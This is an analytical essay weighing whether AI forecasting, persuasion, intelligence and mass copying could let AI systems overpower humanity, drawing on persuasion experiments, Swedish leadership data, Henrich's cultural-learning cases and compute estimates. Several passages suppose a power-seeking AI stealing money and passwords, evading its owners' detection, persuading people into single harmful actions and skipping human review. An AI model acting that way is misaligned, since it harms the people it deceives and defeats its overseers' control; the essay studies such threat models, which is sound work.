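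A more serious worry is that models may copy the market's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A bot that repeats the market price relies on the judgement of everyone who bets there. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the benchmark's 527 forecasters in August and found that none had beaten those prices after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat the prices either, so these questions may be unable to show who has better judgement.

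On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. A year earlier, a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished 37th. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, Hindustan Times reports. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and limits on building data centres. The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

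Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, though only just. AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't meaningfully outperformed them, and in the fairest comparison, between the two Metaculus teams, neither side was clearly better. This could be because both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or because the bots are passing the human level on their way to a much higher one. If bots and people stay roughly level for the next few years while the underlying models keep improving, the first explanation will look much more plausible.

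Their advantage so far seems to come from doing more research rather than deeper insight. Telling the Future says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, and gives the example of Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long. A fast machine can do that analysis, so here too speed leads to better answers.

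A small advantage in forecasting can be worth a lot of money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, equivalent to gaining about 5% a day. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among so many traders a few will do extremely well by luck. The company FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, made 6% on $100,000 in about three months. Such gains also can't continue at the same rate for long, because large bets move the price and the people on the other side eventually run out of money or stop betting.

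### Opinions, donations and self-interest

Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would help much with manipulating people. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy knows how little an intelligence advantage helps. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of AI persuasion so far, which consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

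In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many came back for a second experiment after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

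| Persuader | Average shift compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced its factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from speed rather than better judgement. People who argue with it outside an experiment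 would still face that advantage, because nobody has to slow it down.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the baseline, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

These experiments don't test the second half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. The first three measured opinions, not actions. The donation was an action that cost participants money, but a person who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may be doing what they want. A proper test would need to show whether AI could get people to do something that clearly harms them, such as handing over their savings, and whether it did so better than trained people. Researchers can't ethically let participants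 come to serious harm, but they could use small stakes or study actual fraud.

The results undermine one reason for believing the prediction, that skilled people might already be about as persuasive as anyone can be. They also weaken Barak and Edelman's doubts, but less than it may seem, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, whereas a child wants to keep the toy.

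The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, who might also be hearing from its opponents, whereas an AI that needed a single action, such as opening a door, would have to persuade someone only once.

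### A little better, many times over

Limits on how well anyone can predict the world would protect people less than one might expect, because a side only has to do better than its opponent to win. Suppose two sides meet in a series of independent contests and one has a 55% chance of winning each. That side will win a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 contests more than 99.9% of the time. A gambler with a small advantage can likewise expect to profit over many bets without being able to foresee the outcome of each one.

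This works only if the stronger side can survive losing nearly half the contests. If everything depends on one attempt, its chance of winning is still 55%. People might also respond to the first few losses by refusing to compete again, as they could in a market.

Frequent replanning can also replace long-range prediction. In the weather example, the errors in a navigator's forecast would grow a millionfold in 30 days, but if the navigator took new measurements every day, they would grow by a factor of only about 1.6 between corrections. Chess programs win in a similar way. A program that searches 18 half-moves ahead can't reach the end of a game that lasts 80, but it can choose a promising position, wait for the reply and calculate again.

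Barak and Edelman claim that short-term skill gives little help with long-term aims. A strong objection is that an AI seeking power could pursue one checkable goal after another and get the results of a long-term strategy without having foreseen the whole of it. They could answer that a company, unlike a chess program, often can't judge whether its position has improved. But the AI could count its money, the computers it controlled and the passwords it had stolen.

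Their point that people will have AI too still applies, because people can also replan and can use short-term AI to do it. There is some evidence that this helps. In one study cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If replanning is what matters, the outcome depends largely on which side gets news sooner, acts on it faster and has more reliable tools.

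Replanning is also less useful to an agent that has to avoid being caught. A company can withdraw a bad product and try something else, but an AI whose first theft alerted its owners might not get a second attempt. It would have to predict their reaction correctly the first time.

### Questions that forecasters haven't faced

Nobody knows how well AI forecasts several years ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and the ForecastBench questions with known answers are skewed toward the shortest time spans, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Barak and Edelman's claim is mainly about these longer periods, so the results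 so far hardly test it.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, because someone choosing between two actions has to know what would happen after each. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, and that researchers thought they were still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner, because it may not show what an action would cause. If many people are carrying umbrellas, it will probably rain, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain.

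When forecasters predict something like the price of oil, there is also rarely anyone trying to prove them wrong. But people resisting a machine would have good reason to do what it didn't expect, and they could even choose at random. If a footballer taking a penalty tosses a coin to decide between left and right, even a superhuman goalkeeper who has to dive before the kick will go the wrong way half the time. Choosing at random only helps someone who has at least two good options, though. If the footballer can only kick to the right, the goalkeeper can dive that way without having to predict anything.

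## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

A good forecast is of little use to someone who can't act on it. A clerk who correctly foresees a war can't stop a president who foresees nothing from starting it. People who expect smarter machines to take control often assume that such a machine could reach whatever position it needed. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks they are confusing intelligence with power.

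Patel had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is nearly Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the objection and adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He could instead define intelligence as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes in one's head. But the most powerful people don't have the most of that skill, since, as Patel points out, physicists don't run the world.

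### A definition or a claim

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, greater intelligence brings greater power by definition. Power is the means to bring about outcomes, so anyone who can reliably get the outcomes they want has it. But to be intelligent in this sense, a machine would have to achieve its goals in the world, including against people who resist. High marks in mathematics or programming wouldn't show that it could.

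If intelligence means abstract reasoning, ordinary tests can show that a machine has more of it than people do. Whether better reasoning brings power is then a factual question, and the answer could be no.

The Stalin example is slightly unfair to Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence by how well an agent would do across many environments, not by what it achieved in one. Suppose we score how fully two people achieve their goals, from 0 to 100. The first would score 80 as a head of state and 10 as a village schoolteacher, and the second would score 90 and 30. If the first is the head of state and the second is the schoolteacher, we see 80 against 30, although the second would do better in either job. To compare their abilities, we would have to see how both do in the same job.

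Patel thinks position matters so much because power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and the office would give another person much the same authority. Patel blames games such as Go and Diplomacy for the intuition that power comes mostly from strategic reasoning, since their designers deliberately isolate and reward that skill.

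Comparing only agents in the same position means Stalin is no longer a counterexample to the definition, but it makes the definition less useful for predicting the outcome of a conflict. The definition then implies only that the more intelligent of two agents will generally get more of what it wants if both start from the same position, and people and machines would start from unequal ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is the property to worry about, and that talk of "superintelligence" obscures this. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but a capable system becomes powerful only if it also gets access, resources or authority. People who fear losing control can therefore try to limit either AI's capabilities or the power that capable systems get, and Narayanan and Kapoor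 favour limiting power.

Their distinction is useful in practice, because a bank can decide which payments an AI may approve without settling how intelligent it is. But the two steps aren't fully separate. The AI agents that broke into real organisations during tests in 2026 used their capability to get access nobody had meant to give them.

### Intelligence or "betterness"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than "betterness", or at least mental betterness. He asks readers to imagine that someone discovers a general theory of how to be better. This person uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, then uses those gains to improve the theory, and eventually rules the world. Nobody worries about this happening, because there is little reason to think one theory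 could improve so many unrelated things.

Hanson argues that an "intelligent" person, company or machine just has many useful abilities, so making it more intelligent means improving those abilities one by one. He compares a mind to a city. New York is worth trillions of dollars because people got many details right over a long time, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a rival overnight.

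*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools, and that those tools would help them build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. He understood the most powerful technology of his century far earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding a few years later and his team broke up. Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thinks the problem was that Engelbart's improvements did too little to help the team make further improvements.

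Hanson is right that people often use "intelligence" too broadly. If it includes every ability that might help someone win, then the claim that intelligence wins is uninformative. His claim that there is no general way to improve many mental abilities at once is more doubtful. Different mental tasks might have a mechanism in common, even though better tea and better cars do not. Early language models seem to be an example, since they got better at many tasks just by learning to predict text.

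He allows one exception. A drugged person who can barely think will get better at nearly everything once the drug wears off, because the drug was holding back many abilities at once. A shortage of computing power might hold back a machine's abilities in the same way.

### What future leaders scored at eighteen

The claim that abstract reasoning brings power is easier to test on people. The Swedish army test, whose averages Barak and Edelman cited, gives unusually good data because nearly every young man took it, long before anyone knew who would end up in charge. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results of 1.3 million men with their later careers, including about 26,000 who became chief executives.

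The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated their "noncognitive ability", which included emotional stability, persistence, and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least $1.3 billion had scored above 83% of men on the cognitive test and above 92% on the interview.

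These percentages show how much each trait went along with getting the job. Half of the large-company executives were above their own median, so half came from the top 17% of men in cognitive ability, and the other half came from the remaining 83%. If the median executive is above a share $p$ of all men, then men above that level were more likely than the rest to get the job by this factor:

$$\frac{0.5/(1-p)}{0.5/p} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

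| Trait at eighteen | Share of men below the median large-company executive | How many times likelier men above that level were to get the job |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 74% | about 3 |
| Cognitive ability | 83% | about 5 |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | about 12 |
| All three combined | 95% | about 19 |

Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract reasoning than with height. Among Swedish executives, however, cognitive ability mattered more than height, though running a company is not the extreme power he had in mind.

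Adams and colleagues estimated how much weight each trait had in predicting who became a chief executive. Noncognitive ability, assessed by interview, got 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. But the three traits together were far from enough to make someone a chief executive. For every large-company executive, more than a hundred men with traits at least as good as the median executive's were working in lower management. The executives earned about twelve times as much as men outside the well-paid professions in the study, and still just under ten times as much after allowing for all three traits.

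Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, the average mayor scored higher than about 75% of men, and the average member of parliament higher than about 80%. Academic economists and political scientists scored higher than both, but had some of the lowest leadership scores in the comparison.

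Family privilege doesn't explain most of the elected politicians' advantage on the cognitive test. They also outscored their own brothers, by 70% of the margin by which they outscored men in general. But the psychologists who rated leadership had already seen each man's cognitive result, so the leadership and cognitive scores aren't independent.

The link may also weaken near the top of the income scale. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a study of 59,387 Swedish men in which those with higher intelligence scores earned more overall, but not among the very highest or lowest earners. Adams and colleagues, however, found that chief executives' pay kept rising with their traits, though these traits explained little of the differences in pay among them.

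### Why the most powerful are rarely the smartest

None of this means that intelligence hardly matters. In any large population, the people who come first in one thing will rarely come first in another, even if the two are closely related. Suppose that ability and career success both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$. People who are $z$ standard deviations above average in success will, on average, be this far above average in ability:

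$$\text{expected ability} = r \times z$$

Roughly one in 9,000 of the Swedish men ran a large company. If we treat those jobs as the top of a single scale of success, the men who held them were about four standard deviations above average. A correlation of 0.25 between ability and success would then put their ability about one standard deviation above average, higher than that of 84% of men. The actual figure was 83%, which a modest correlation is enough to explain.

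If the correlation were 0.8, which would make ability by far the biggest influence on success, the executives would average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. About 900 of the 1.3 million men would still score higher. Patel's observation that physicists don't run the world is therefore weak evidence, because we would expect it whether intelligence mattered a little or a lot.

### Nations and their test scores

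Patel thinks intelligence does more for groups than for individuals, citing the economist Garett Jones. A person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a country's average score correlates strongly with how well the country does. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones attributes the difference to spillovers. Whatever their own scores, people benefit from having neighbours who save more, cooperate more and choose better policies. As separate evidence, he compared decades of experiments in which students played a game that tempts each of two players to cheat, although both do best over time by cooperating. Students at universities with higher average entrance scores cooperated more often.

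Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Trevithick got little power from his intelligence, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

The national data are weak evidence that intelligence makes countries rich. Wealth pays for schools, food and medicine, which raise test scores, so even a strong correlation may exist because wealth raises scores. Average scores rose a great deal in many countries during the twentieth century, too quickly to be explained by changes in inherited ability. The best-known collection of national averages also relies on small and unrepresentative samples for many poor countries, and critics found that its compilers had left out studies with higher scores. People who have never taken a written test may do badly on one even if they reason well.

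Some countries' fortunes have also diverged without any plausible difference in intelligence. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and the South is now many times richer. The Trevithick example has the same weakness, because Britain also had coal, a navy and secure property rights, and nobody had measured its population's intelligence.

If Jones is right despite this, intelligence brings power mainly when many minds work together, so it would help large numbers of AI copies more than it would help a single brilliant machine.

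### Comparing species instead

People who fear superintelligent AI can reasonably reply that the Swedish data only compare humans with one another, and that the differences between human brains may be tiny compared with the difference between people and a future machine. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball team will win, but a team of men of average height would lose to any professional team. Similarly, we can't use data on politicians and executives to predict what would happen if one side's intelligence were far outside the human range.

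If this reply is right, the human data also can't be used to argue that a much larger gap in intelligence would bring power. Nor can anyone extend the Swedish pattern to a machine "forty standard deviations above average", because IQ scores only rank people against one another, so a score far beyond any person's has no meaning.

People who think greater intelligence brings greater power compare humans with other species. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) writes that humans are dominant because of their brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth. Human brains produced complex societies and the accumulation of technology. Bostrom defines intelligence broadly, to include creativity, social intuition and wisdom.

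Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tells the same story from the viewpoint of an observer millions of years ago. Predators evolved claws and prey evolved armour, and for ages no species won. Then came a soft animal with no claws, shell or venom. The observer would have dismissed the idea that it could one day cut stone or melt metal, let alone alter DNA, because its body could do none of these things.

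Yudkowsky wants "intelligence" to mean whatever mental abilities the first humans had, rather than book learning. He mocks people who say success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". To those who ask where an AI would get money, he answers that the first humans had none either, and that people imagined money into existence.

The joke about charisma is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine could never learn social skills, but not everything that happens in a brain is intelligence. Ambition and calm under pressure also depend on the brain, and trust in a leader depends on the brains of the followers. Yudkowsky could count all of these as intelligence, but his definition would then be close to the "betterness" that Hanson complains about. If he leaves them out, the Swedish interviews show that they matter separately from intelligence.

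Another part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". According to Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is about six times as large. The basic layout is the same as a chimpanzee's. A fairly small change in the brain therefore came before an enormous change in what the species could do, and a few late improvements to an AI might have a similar effect. Yudkowsky admits that this evidence is only suggestive.

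*General intelligence*, an online encyclopaedia entry, contrasts human intelligence with that of other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Chimpanzees can learn far fewer skills than people can.

The human brain evolved long before people gained their present power, which makes it hard to credit that power to the brain alone. Our species is around 300,000 years old, and for well over nine-tenths of that time people lived in small groups by hunting and gathering. Nobody has found a change in the brain that would explain farming or the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern people would count as "superintelligent" next to their distant ancestors because of better knowledge and tools, not better biology. Yudkowsky is right that people had to invent guns, but nobody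 ever made one without using knowledge and tools that came from others.

### Starving where other people live well

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet because they learn from one another, so that useful knowledge builds up over generations until it far exceeds what any individual could invent. He thinks people aren't very impressive without that knowledge. His best evidence comes from explorers who lacked the knowledge they needed for the place they were in.

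In April 1848, 105 men from Sir John Franklin's British expedition abandoned their ships in the ice off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. All of them died, although the Netsilik Inuit raised families in the same region. In winter, the Netsilik hunted seals through the ice. A hunter's dog sniffed out a breathing hole under the snow, and the hunter felt the hole's shape with a curved probe. He then waited for a scrap of down to move as the seal came up, and struck with a harpoon whose head detached inside the animal. The Netsilik burned the seal's fat in a stone lamp, which gave heat and melted ice for drinking water.

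Any of the sailors could have understood each of these steps, but working out the whole sequence before starving was much harder, because a hunter who gets one step wrong may catch nothing. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island half a century later. He learned about clothing, sledges and snow houses from the Netsilik, and his crew fared well.

The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They knew the local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, so they gathered it and ate large amounts every day. They grew steadily weaker and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that probably made it much less harmful, but the explorers had not copied their method. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party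 arrived.

Explorers differ from local people in many ways besides knowledge. Franklin's men were ill, and there were too many of them for the land to feed easily. Another of Henrich's cases avoids this problem because it involves one community whose knowledge changed while its members' brains stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic in north-western Greenland killed many of the oldest and most skilled Polar Inuit. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, so they couldn't hunt caribou, and their numbers fell. About forty years later, Inuit from the Baffin Island area arrived and taught them these skills again.

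Henrich also cites an experiment comparing 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right. On tests of social skills, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes roughly a third. Adults would beat chimpanzees on the first set of tests too. Henrich would attribute this to years of learning from other people how to count and use tools, but adults' brains have also matured, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

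Acquiring a culture takes a certain kind of brain, so culture isn't an alternative to intelligence. Chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to talk or do arithmetic. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't deny the role of culture. Bostrom lists accumulated knowledge among the things that brains made possible, and Sotala notes in his summary that a cat's knowledge dies with the cat, while a human engineer draws on the work of others.

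Henrich's evidence undermines the inference that smarter machines would dominate people because people dominate chimpanzees. If people dominate because they passed a threshold that allowed knowledge to accumulate, then the gap between people and chimpanzees comes mostly from that accumulated knowledge. A machine could reason much better than a person and still not have that kind of advantage, because people are already past the threshold.

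### A machine that starts with the library

Machines would not be as helpless as Franklin's sailors, who had plenty of brainpower but no inherited knowledge. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of how the Netsilik hunted seals. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that each new copy of a machine mind could begin with everything its predecessors had learned, while every human child has to start again.

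A machine that learned only what people already know could still have an advantage over each of them, because no person can read more than a tiny part of the written record. A reader of Patel's essay argues that physicists often understand little about politics, and politicians don't see what physics would let them do with their authority, whereas one AI could understand both. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from human specialists that one mind can't have both technical and political skill. Patel concedes that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training AI to write software, for example, will produce them.

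Some human knowledge has never been written down. Surgeons and chip-makers learn much of their work by practising beside skilled colleagues, and companies keep some methods secret. A machine trained on text may know that nardoo is an edible Australian fern but miss a step in preparing it that nobody wrote down. It would have to fill such gaps by watching people or running slow experiments.

To gain an advantage over humanity as a whole, a machine would have to produce new knowledge and keep others from using it. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson notes that innovations differ greatly in how widely they are shared. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, while farming and industry spread widely enough to benefit many societies. He thinks this difference arose mainly because information about farming and industry leaked more easily.

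Chimpanzees can watch people use tools without being able to copy most of what they see. People would be in a similar position with machines if they could not understand and use what the machines discovered. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that has an explanation, they could catch up, given access to the discovery and enough time. If some discoveries are too complicated for any person to follow, people would have to rely on other machines to use them.

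The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out where a machine's power comes from. Humans never depended on chimpanzees for authority or food, but today's AI systems run on chips and electricity that people provide. Yudkowsky's remark that money exists because people believe in it also supports his opponents' case, because people can refuse to accept a machine's money. However, companies have strong reasons to hand decisions to AI systems that make a profit, whereas chimpanzees never put humans in charge of anything.

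Hanson (2012), in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, suggests that the source of power doesn't matter. He regards future machines as humanity's descendants, and argues that the trouble comes from their having greater capacity and different values, whether that capacity comes from intelligence or physical strength. He is right that losing to strength would be no better than losing to intelligence, but the source matters for anticipating the danger. Someone who thinks power follows from reasoning ability will watch test scores, while someone who agrees with Patel will also want to know which bank accounts, weapons and power stations an AI controls, and whether people could take them back.

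## Could speed and numbers suffice without superhuman judgement?

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Even if each copy had only the judgement of a capable person, together they might overwhelm the people who resisted them. Bostrom counts this kind of collective advantage as a form of superintelligence if it is large enough.

### Several hundred million remote workers

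Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He asks what would happen if AIs tried to do this, and leaves aside whether they would want to.

He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computation than running one copy, so the computers that trained it can run a great many copies afterwards. If training takes $C$ operations and each copy uses $r$ operations a second, then the computation that went into training could instead run this many copies for a year:

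$$N = \frac{C}{r \times 31{,}500{,}000}$$

Karnofsky assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ operations and that a copy uses $10^{14}$ a second. If training lasts a year, dividing the first number by the second, and then by the number of seconds in a year, gives about 300 million copies that the training computers could run at once. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. If training took three months instead, the computers used for it could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

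The figures are adapted from a report by AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI will need. Karnofsky assumes such AI arrives around 2036. He says the report's central estimates would give even more copies, but later.

Three hundred million is still far fewer than the number of people, so his argument also depends on the copies multiplying and working together. He expects them to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

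### Checking the number against today's hardware

A training run of $10^{30}$ operations was far out of reach at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI then had the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each performs about a quadrillion operations a second at full speed, so together they would have needed about 18 years. But OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Two more years of that growth would cut the time to little more than a year, or somewhat longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Karnofsky's training figure could therefore be within reach well before 2036.

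At his running cost, the same chips could have run about 17 million copies at full speed. In October 2025, Epoch AI used a different method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks AI could already do. GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text, a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of about 80 million people.

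However, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the same output equalled the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Karnofsky's number is therefore at the top of the range for 2025. GPT-5 could also do only some of a remote worker's tasks.

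More capable systems might also cost more to run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that if developers improve a model by giving it 100 times as much computation per task, the same hardware can run only 1% as many copies. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace. If so, they couldn't immediately earn enough to pay for more copies, and people would have some time to study them.

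It is also unclear where the extra chips would come from. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If the number of copies grew only as fast as capacity, going from 300 million to five billion would take more than two years, unless the copies found more efficient ways to run. They would also compete with paying customers for chips.

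Developers can run fewer, faster copies of a model on the same hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The faster copies would be more useful when each step of a task depends on the one before, because extra copies would have to wait for the previous step to finish.

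### Amdahl's law

Most projects include some work that neither faster AI nor more copies of it can speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing software and 20 spent waiting for other people. If AI writes the software 50 times faster, the writing takes 1.6 days. The waiting still takes 20 days, so the whole project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

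*Amdahl's law*, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to describe the limits of computers with many processors, gives the general rule:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that can be sped up, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole project becomes. As $s$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)$.

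| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share runs 50 times faster | Upper limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times faster | 5 times |
| 95% | 14.5 times faster | 20 times |
| 99% | 33.6 times faster | 100 times |

When AI speeds up 80% of the work in a project, doing that work 1,000 times faster instead of 50 times faster raises the speedup of the whole project only from 4.6 times to just under 5 times. Enabling AI to do another 15% of the work triples the overall speedup.

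The law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. Many copies could start 10,000 of these projects on the same day and finish them all 21.6 days later, provided the projects weren't all waiting for the same people. This helps an attacker who needs only one of many attempts to work, unless the first failure alerts everyone.

### More code than finished software

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible without changing what it does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

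Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude also wrote code faster than people could review it, so review became a bottleneck. In September 2026, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its overall progress due to AI. Amdahl's law shows how this is possible. Even if half of the company's work ran 52 times as fast, with the other half unchanged, the whole would run slightly less than twice as fast.

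There is similar evidence from outside the AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. These are their estimates for people who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

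| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common in four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in the apps' first three months had not risen.

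Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. If both had equal weight, the output of a stage would be:

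$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $X$ is the output of the previous stage and $H$ is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling $X$ raises $Y$ by about 21%. An unlimited amount of $X$ raises it by only 26%, because the people at that stage can't do any more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a large increase in code can produce so little extra software.

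The study isn't an experiment, so developers who adopt AI tools may differ from others in ways that the matching missed. It can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. If developers also put more improvements into each release, counting releases would understate the gain.

The evidence from software companies may understate what AIs could do on their own in a conflict with people. The bottleneck was mostly people checking AI's work, and AIs acting against people wouldn't wait for their approval. But people check code because mistakes cause problems, and AIs that skipped the checks would have to accept more mistakes or find them themselves.

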